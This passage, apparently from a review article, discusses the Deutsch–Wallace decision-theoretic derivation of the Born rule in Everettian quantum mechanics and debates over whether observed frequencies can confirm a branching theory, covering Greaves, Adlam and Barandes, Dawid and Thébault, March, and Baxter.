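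The purchase was rational even though a successor who recorded 50 A's lost 35, because the buyer took the losing branches into account in proportion to their weight. Wallace's answer to such a successor is blunter: "Ultimately, some people get unlucky." He goes too far when he adds that, according to the Born rule, we should not care about the unlucky cases. If every losing successor also had to pay a penalty of 200, the average would fall by about 8, more than the expected profit of 5, and the buyer should refuse the tickets. A successor who has lost money but remains certain of the weights should still buy the next ticket at 0.85. Whether a record of 50 A's should reduce that certainty is a question about evidence.

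Some critics say that a strategy can't be rational if those who adopt it know that it will mislead some of their successors. Wallace replies with an example in which the British government says that it openly watches one person in ten million, chosen at random. Anyone under surveillance has good reason to suspect that the real number is much higher, but if the government is honest, the five or six people being watched will be mistaken. The example shows that a reasonable policy can predictably mislead a few people. It won't persuade someone who doubts that weight matters, though, because the people misled in the example are few by head count, while the misled successors are few only by weight.

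### Are the axioms requirements of rationality?

The philosopher David Albert proposed a deliberately absurd rival to the Born rule, in which you care about each successor in proportion to branch weight multiplied by body mass, because there is more of you on branches where you are fatter. Wallace replies that this rule violates diachronic consistency. Under it, a bet that pays 1 on one of two equally weighted branches is worth 0.5 if both successors weigh 70 kilograms, but about 0.53 if the winner gains 10 kilograms. The agent before branching therefore wants the winner to gain weight and the loser to lose it, even if neither successor wants to change, and might hire minders to enforce the diets.

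Wallace concedes that a conflict between earlier and later selves isn't always irrational. A person who made a single copy and sent it to do an unpleasant job might be callous but not irrational. But he argues that Everettian branching never stops, so an agent in constant conflict with every successor couldn't carry out any plan. This is a good reason to avoid Albert's rule, but it is less clearly a reason to accept diachronic consistency in every case. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* objects that Wallace hasn't explained why preferences on one branch must ignore what happens on the others.

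Kent and the philosopher Huw Price doubt that rationality requires an agent to average over successors. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Price 2008) examines Deutsch's use of decision theory, and Wallace discusses a rule of distributive justice he attributes to Price. Under this rule, an agent treats successors as a just ruler treats subjects, and won't let one suffer badly so that the others can benefit. Taking a small risk of disaster, which would probably harm nobody in a single world, is certain to harm someone in a branching world.

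Wallace answers that an agent with this concern can assign terrible outcomes very low utility and still average utilities by branch weight. An agent who refuses to allow any branch of suffering, however small its weight, violates continuity. Wallace admits that the proof needs continuity mainly to exclude infinite utilities, and that one could extend the Born rule to allow them.

This covers an agent who especially dislikes suffering, but it is harder to apply to one who dislikes inequality, because whether a successor's share is unfair depends on what the others receive. Wallace considers a similar case, suggested by the philosopher Adam Elga, of a student who would like one successor to study physics and another to study history. He counts studying history under such an arrangement as a different reward from simply studying history. The same approach would work for inequality, but Wallace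 acknowledges that it can't be used for every reward. If the value of every reward depended on how it came about, the same reward could never appear in two different acts, and decision theory couldn't be applied.

### Does the theorem assume what it should prove?

Hsu argues that these derivations are circular because they assume we are on a non-maverick branch. The derivations describe how people should reason when their records fit the Born rule and their measuring devices work normally. They don't explain why we are on such a branch.

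The agent's past results don't appear in the theorem. March (2023), in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, states it as a rule about conditional credence, or degree of belief. Given Everettian quantum mechanics and a particular quantum state, one's credence in a result should equal its Born value. The rule applies equally to someone whose notebook shows 50 A's, so the proof doesn't assume a normal branch in the way Hsu suggests. It still leaves open his question about why our own records look normal, because a rule for valuing future branches doesn't explain how we came to be on this one.

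The theorem requires agents whose successors are on separate branches, so it is also open to the circularity that Strasberg and colleagues noticed in arguments from small overlaps. If the small interference terms between branches are negligible only because they are improbable, the proof assumes the Born rule it is meant to derive. Hsu makes this objection, as do the philosophers Baker, Dawid and Thébault.

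In *Incoherent?*, Franklin (2023) replies that one can neglect these terms because they hardly affect how each branch evolves. His example is Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that moves chaotically. If Hyperion were isolated, quantum interference would make its motion differ radically from the classical prediction in less than 20 years. But sunlight suppresses the interference almost instantly, and astronomers observe the classical chaotic motion. This prediction of classical motion isn't about probabilities. The calculations behind it use averages weighted by squared amplitudes, but Franklin compares these to a ball's centre of mass, which is also a weighted average and doesn't involve chance.

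Franklin has doubts about the decision-theoretic approach himself, and aims only to show, without assuming probabilities, that branches exist. His reply is convincing for branches of ordinary weight. The lightest branches are a harder case, because interference may be common among branches of extremely low amplitude, a possibility Greaves credits to Wallace. If so, she thinks neglecting these branches would require something like probability after all.

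### Success without rationality

Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone should be rational in Wallace's sense. The usual answer is that rational people are more likely to succeed, but Everettians can't say this until they have derived a notion of likelihood. And some people will succeed by consistently doing the opposite of what good sense recommends. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after a character in the television comedy *Seinfeld* who tries this.

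Suppose a Costanza agent pays 0.85 before each of the hundred measurements for a ticket that pays 1 if the result is B, which has weight 0.1. This agent profits in as many sequences as someone who bets on A at the same price, since each needs at least 86 results of the chosen kind. The sequences in which the bettor on A profits have a total weight of 0.927, and those in which the Costanza agent profits have a total weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only the weights favour betting on A, so the example can't convince anyone who doesn't already accept that weights matter.

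However, Wallace's theorem shows only that anyone who ranks these bets differently must violate one of the axioms. It doesn't guarantee success. Everettians can also point out that single-world theories need a similar justification. As Wallace notes, philosophers usually just postulate that people should match their credences to the chances they know, and telling a doubter that this will probably work relies on probability again.

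Adlam and Barandes also refuse to treat the Born rule as a basic principle of rationality, as Greaves is prepared to do, for two reasons. First, someone who declined to follow the rule could not be given a reason to change. Second, rules of rationality should apply very widely, whereas most possible worlds have no branching quantum state with amplitudes. Greaves's comparison with self-interest helps with the first objection, since there is no compelling argument for self-interest either. The second objection is a reason to want a theorem like Wallace's, which tries to derive the Born rule from more general rules.

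Their other argument concerns Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Some defenders of the Born rule argue that violating it exposes an agent to such a loss. But Everettian quantum mechanics also contains what Adlam and Barandes call "super-maverick" branches, where the bet breaks down, for example because the bookmaker spontaneously fails to go through with it. So the loss is not guaranteed on every branch, and calling the exceptions improbable would assume the Born rule.

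Wallace has suggested that structures of extremely low amplitude aren't robustly real and are just a "trick of the light". Adlam and Barandes ask what would set the threshold, and what would guarantee that every super-maverick branch falls below it. They contrast ignoring these branches with treating a slightly flattened planet as a perfect sphere. Newtonian mechanics predicts what we would observe for either shape, so physicists can check that the difference is small. They can't do the same check for super-maverick branches, because without a probability rule many-worlds theory doesn't predict what we would observe if those branches were kept.

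Branches where the bookmaker fails to pay are a serious problem for Dutch-book arguments, but Wallace's 2009 proof doesn't use one. In his proof, such a branch can be treated as one without the reward and counted by its weight. The difficulty returns in the axiom that some act gives a reward to all the agent's successors. If the payment always fails in a few super-maverick branches, no real act does this. Wallace could call the axiom an idealisation and appeal to continuity, the principle that a small enough change to an act won't reverse a preference. But "small" here means small in amplitude, and a critic who doubts that low-weight branches matter less has little reason to accept this principle. Wallace defends it on the grounds that no physical agent could distinguish between acts with unlimited precision.

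## Whether observed frequencies can confirm the theory when every sequence occurs

Physicists accept the Born rule largely because the frequencies they record agree with it. Everettians need those frequencies to support quantum mechanics as they interpret it, too. They don't need the frequencies to favour Everett's theory over one with collapse, since both give the same statistics for every experiment so far. But a record of 90 A's in 100 measurements may not be able to support a theory on which other observers record 50 A's, or none.

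In Bayesian updating, a person multiplies their credence in each theory by its likelihood, the probability the theory gives to the evidence, and then rescales the results to add up to one. With a branching theory, the likelihood depends on how one describes the evidence. If the evidence is that the observed sequence occurs on some branch, the likelihood of Everettian quantum mechanics is always one, because every sequence is certain to occur on some branch. In a 2007 paper, *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves calls this way of updating Naive Conditionalization.

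Giving any observed sequence probability 1 under Everett's theory, because every sequence occurs, has absurd results. Someone might give Everett's theory one chance in a million and a collapse theory the rest, and then record a particular sequence with 90 A's. The collapse theory gave that sequence a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so Everett's theory would now be favoured by about 130 million to one. A sequence with 50 A's would favour it much more, because the collapse theory makes such a sequence far less probable. Also, no record could favour either of two branching theories that give A different weights.

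The evidence could instead be "I see this sequence," which is closer to what an experimenter learns. But then the likelihood is missing, because although the quantum state gives the sequence a weight, it isn't obvious why that weight should be the probability that this particular observer sees it.

### Using weights as likelihoods

Greaves's answer is a rule she calls Extended Conditionalization. Before a measurement, an observer divides their credence in each theory among the possible results, using chances if the theory has a single history and branch weights if it has many. After seeing the result, they discard the shares assigned to the other results and rescale the rest to sum to one. Suppose an observer has credence one-third in each of three theories: a collapse theory that gives result A a chance of 0.9, Everett's theory with a branch weight of 0.9 for A, and a rival that gives A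 a chance of 0.5. Seeing A raises their credence in the collapse theory and Everett's theory equally, to 0.39 each, and lowers their credence in the rival to 0.22.

Greaves argues that dividing the credence in proportion to branch weight follows if the decision-theoretic programme works. An agent who cares about successors in proportion to branch weight, and who wants them to have good beliefs, will choose this rule for them because it gives the best weighted average. She also adapts a Dutch-book argument, though she accepts that such arguments may show only that breaking the rule is imprudent. Her version also has the problem that in super-maverick branches the bookmaker fails to complete the set of bets, so the agent escapes the loss.

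The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to Greaves that how much someone cared about a branch yesterday seems irrelevant to what its inhabitants should believe today, and that for measurements made before we were born, there was no such person. Greaves replies that one can ask directly what credence an observer should have after the measurement but before looking, and either accept the Born rule as basic or apply a symmetry argument like Deutsch's. The argument about predecessors is then only a check that the two perspectives agree. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves a rule about self-locating uncertainty in need of justification. Tappenden (2009), in *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse*, likewise gives the uncertainty between measuring and looking an essential role in confirmation.

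Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, set out an account of confirmation that covers branching theories without presupposing that any of them is correct. It builds on older work by Savage and de Finetti, as Greaves explained in a talk, *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem*. The agent has preferences between bets on a repeatable experiment, and these preferences are exchangeable, which means that the order of results doesn't matter. A ticket that pays on the sequence AAB is worth as much as one that pays on ABA. De Finetti proved that if this holds for runs of any length, the agent bets as though every trial had the same unknown probability p of giving A. A ticket that pays 1 on a particular sequence of n results, k of them A's, is worth

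∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p),

where μ describes how the agent's confidence is spread over the possible values of p.

p is a chance if the world has a single history and a branch weight if it branches. The agent learns about p the same way in both cases, and their confidence concentrates around the observed frequency as results accumulate. An agent who starts with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 will pay 0.5 for a ticket on A before the first trial, and about 0.89 after recording 90 A's in 100 trials.

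Exchangeability doesn't by itself lead to the Born rule. Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, uses it to defend a form of branch counting.

### Ninety A's and fifty A's

Suppose that two branching theories give A weights of 0.9 and 0.5, and that all the observers start with equal credence in both. If weights serve as likelihoods, a sequence with k A's in 100 trials favours 0.9 over 0.5 by a factor of

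(0.9/0.5)ᵏ × (0.1/0.5)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

For observers who see 90 A's, this likelihood ratio is about 10¹⁶. For those who see 50, it is about 10⁻²², so they should favour 0.5 by about 10²² to one. The ratio passes 1 between 73 and 74 A's.

If the true weight is 0.9, everyone who records 73 or fewer A's reaches a false conclusion by sound reasoning, and all these people exist. Their branches have about 1.2 millionths of the total weight but make up all but about 8 in every 10 million of the possible sequences.

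An experimenter in a single world where A has a chance of 0.9 can make the same mistake, again with a chance of about 1.2 in a million. The mistake probably won't happen in a single world, but in a branching world it certainly happens in some branches, and it is rare only in the sense that those branches have little total weight.

Other evidence can also outweigh a misleading run. An experimenter with 50 A's would usually know of many other phenomena that depend on the Born rule, such as the rates at which atoms emit light. If that earlier evidence favoured 0.9 by 10⁴⁰ to one, the combined evidence would still favour it by more than 10¹⁷ to one, and it would be sensible to conclude that the apparatus was faulty. This argument helps people whose results are misleading in only one laboratory, but not those whose earlier records were misleading too. It also relies on the same rule for interpreting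 the earlier evidence.

Kent uses toy universes in *One world versus many* to attack this kind of reasoning. In one of them, pressing a button replaces a world with two copies, one where a machine prints 0 and one where it prints 1, and the laws give the copies no weights. After a hundred presses, some inhabitants have records with ninety 0s. If they learn as Greaves and Myrvold recommend, they will wrongly conclude that 0 has a weight of about 0.9.

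That is a real limitation, but single-world reasoning shares it. A single world could contain a sequence with ninety 0's that no law of chance produced, and its inhabitants would still infer a chance of about 0.9. Greaves makes the related point that an indeterministic theory without chances would have the same trouble with evidence as a branching theory without weights. Everett's theory does have weights, but the toy universe shows that regular frequencies on one's own branch can't establish that the weights are related to those frequencies.

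### What an observer learns by looking

Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, argues that on Everett's theory no result could confirm quantum mechanics over any other theory that allows the result. Suppose someone knows that a machine will copy them and put the copies in different rooms. When each copy opens its eyes, it learns which room it is in, but nothing new about the world as a whole. An observer who knows that every result will occur is in the same position. Adlam adopts the principle that information about one's own location should never change one's beliefs about the world as a whole. If that is right, an Everettian can learn from a measurement which branch they are on, but not whether Everett's theory is true.

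Greaves's rule, Extended Conditionalization, violates this principle, and Adlam gives an independent reason to reject the rule. Some rules for self-locating belief give each new copy of an observer as much credence as the original had, and then rescale the credences. Under such a rule, a person who suspects that something is repeatedly copying their brain becomes more and more certain of it as the supposed copies multiply, regardless of what the person observes. Adlam argues that Greaves's rule has the same defect when branching replaces copying.

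Under Greaves's rule, branching alone doesn't change an observer's total credence in a branching theory. If that credence is 0.2, then after a measurement with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the two branches get shares of 0.18 and 0.02, which still add up to 0.2. A hundred further measurements would divide the same 0.2 among far more branches, and only an observed result could change the total.

Another of Adlam's objections is harder to answer. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the name "Heads" goes to a group of 95 women or to a group of five. Learning that Liz is in the Heads group makes it 95 percent likely that Heads is the larger group, because Liz could have been in either. But if we learn only that some woman in the Heads group is in the Heads group, we learn nothing about its size. On Adlam's view, an Everettian observer is in the second situation. Before the measurement, nothing picks out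 the successor who will see A except that outcome, so we can't treat that successor as a random sample from all the successors.

The philosopher Darren Bradley thinks observed frequencies can confirm many-worlds theory even if every sequence occurs. According to Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, Bradley takes the evidence to include both the result and how the observer learned it. If a measurement has two results of equal weight and there is a single history, an observer has probability 1/2 of seeing "up." The probability is also 1/2 if there are two branches and the observer's location is in effect a random draw from them. Seeing "up" therefore favours neither the single-history theory nor the branching one.

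Wilson accepts the conclusion but finds a gap in the argument. Bradley shows that the draw can't be certain to produce both results, then treats it as random, though it could still favour one of them. Wilson fills the gap by noting that two branches of equal weight are symmetric. Branches with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are not symmetric, and giving them equal credence would contradict the Born rule. The draw would have to favour A by nine to one, so it can't explain why weight matters.

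Bradley and Wilson disagree about a related puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. "Halfers" think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3. The thirder answer seems to threaten Everettian confirmation, because if extra awakenings make tails more likely, extra observers might seem to make a branching theory more likely, whatever they observe. The philosopher Peter Lewis had argued that Everettians must therefore be halfers. Bradley agreed and defended the halfer answer.

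Wilson is a thirder, and adapts an argument by Adam Elga. The experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, since they will wake Beauty on Monday in any case. If she knew it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, the chance of heads in a fair toss that hasn't happened yet. That makes Monday-with-heads and Monday-with-tails equally likely. She also has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday if the coin lands tails, so all three possibilities get 1/3.

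Wilson denies that anything similar happens to an Everettian. Beauty may wake on a day that exists for her only because a chance event went a particular way, so she can no longer simply match her credence to the coin's chance. No chance event decides whether Everett's theory is true, and a measurement removes no evidence about it. If this is right, Everettians can be thirders without treating the number of branches as evidence for their theory. They still face Adlam's question of why an observer's location should behave like a random draw, and why the draw should follow the weights.

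### Is the Deutsch–Wallace theorem redundant?

The Deutsch–Wallace theorem seems to supply the missing connection between weights and credences, but *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics* (Dawid and Thébault, 2014) argues that it either conflicts with learning from frequencies or adds nothing to it. Suppose a radioactive isotope consistently decays in a pattern that violates the Born rule. A sensible scientist would bet on the observed pattern, but the theorem requires a committed Everettian to keep betting on the Born rule. The data can't refute the theorem, which rests on principles of rationality, or Everett's theory, which allows every pattern. If the isotope does obey the Born rule, experience already gives us reason to bet on it, so the theorem isn't needed.

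One argument uses a joke theory of heaven to illustrate the difference between betting and prediction. The theory gives a one-in-a-million chance of an afterlife, where people who bet on it get a million pounds and people who bet against it get one pound. Betting on the afterlife is rational, but finding that there isn't one would be no evidence against the theory. The comparison with many-worlds theory is weaker than it looks, because the bet is attractive for the size of its prize, while the bettor's credence in an afterlife stays at one in a million. The Deutsch–Wallace theorem separates the weight of a branch from the value of the reward on it, so an Everettian who uses the theorem isn't confusing a good prize with a likely one.

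March replies to the charge of conflict by treating the theorem as a rule about conditional credence. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in Everett's theory with weight 0.9 for A, and 1/2 in a rival that gives A a chance of 0.5. They should value a ticket that pays 1 if A occurs at 0.7. If they then record 50 A's in 100 trials, their credence in the first theory falls to nearly zero and they should value the ticket at about 0.5, which follows both the theorem and the evidence. Only people who rule out every rival in advance must keep valuing the ticket at 0.9, and evidence would be just as unable to change their minds about a theory with a single history.

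This removes the conflict if the person uses weights as likelihoods when updating. Dawid and Thébault could say that this use of weights is the step in dispute.

March argues that the theorem is not redundant, because it makes the Born rule a prediction of Everett's theory, and without a prediction there is nothing for the frequencies to confirm. One could weight branches in other ways, such as by how many socks they contain. Past frequencies also don't determine the probabilities for kinds of experiment that nobody has performed, but the Born rule covers them all.

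Dawid and Thébault grant that Greaves and Myrvold's framework responds to evidence, but they call it an "empty shell." They compare it to a theory of gases that lacks Newton's force law, to which physicists simply add the measured distribution of molecular speeds. Physicists could change that addition to fit any speeds they measured without changing the rest of the theory. March agrees that the framework alone doesn't connect Everett's theory to the Born rule. The theorem could make that connection, but only for someone who accepts its axioms, including the disputed one about indifference to branching.

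Adlam doubts that even a perfect theorem about rational choice would be enough to let observed frequencies confirm many-worlds theory. It would show that people should act as if their credences followed the Born rule, whereas scientists want their beliefs to be true. Everettians can't say that following the rule tends to produce true beliefs without relying on branch weights.

### Postulating the Born rule

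Adlam and Barandes argue that Everettians can't simply add the Born rule to the theory as an axiom instead of deriving it. Physical axioms have to be about fundamental things, whereas branches and observers emerge through decoherence. Similarly, someone who has derived the existence of tables and chairs from chemistry can't then add an axiom that they are all yellow. The probabilities would also have no event to apply to, because nothing in the theory selects a branch. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43 percent is only a fraction until someone draws a marble.

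Adlam and Barandes also reject the idea that past success could justify the Born rule. Induction works only if the future resembles the past in the right way, which could be true of a single world. In a branching world, whether an experimenter got 90 A's or 50 in the last hundred trials, some of her successors will get 90 in the next hundred and others will get 10, so past results make no difference to which futures exist. One might add an axiom that we are on a branch that will stay regular, but they object that no observation could support it.

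Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, defends the postulate, applying it to the records that an observer's future successors will hold. All the records will exist, but each successor will have only one. He compares this to dealing four aces to four players, one each. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, yet each player has a probability of 1/4 of getting it. Baxter admits that the players, unlike an observer's successors, are separate people before the deal. He argues that this difference doesn't matter, because the postulate supplies the probabilities and each successor is as much a continuation of the observer as the survivor of a collapse would be.

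His answer to the yellow chairs is that the quantum state already fixes the weight of every record. The postulate gives that weight a meaning without changing anything physical, whereas a chair's colour is a physical fact that its chemistry already determines. This is a good answer, because physical laws can refer to derived quantities. Branches have fuzzy edges, which makes their weights slightly imprecise, but this is no worse than the slight vagueness in a chair's exact mass.

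Baxter points out that Adlam and Barandes call regular branches "very rare," which is true if all sequences count equally but not if they are weighted. Given the postulate, a long run will very probably match the Born rule, and an observer's own sequence has a likelihood, so it can count for or against the theory. Adlam and Barandes's argument about induction therefore depends on already having excluded the postulate.

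Baxter's main defence is that collapse theories postulate the Born rule too. Collapse leaves one result, but that doesn't explain why A should have probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Baxter is right, so critics can't fault Everettians merely for failing to derive the number. But adding the postulate weakens an argument Everettians often make for their theory, that it adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation.

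The comparison is less convincing about what the added law does. In a collapse theory, the law concerns which of several possible histories actually happens. Suppose two versions of Everett's theory have the same quantum state, but one postulates the Born rule and the other postulates different probabilities for the same records. Both contain the same branches, with the same observers holding the same notebooks. Baxter could reply that two collapse theories with different chances can also match in everything that actually happens. But those theories differ in how likely that history was to happen instead of another, whereas all the histories happen in both Everettian versions, which differ only in what an observer should expect to find.
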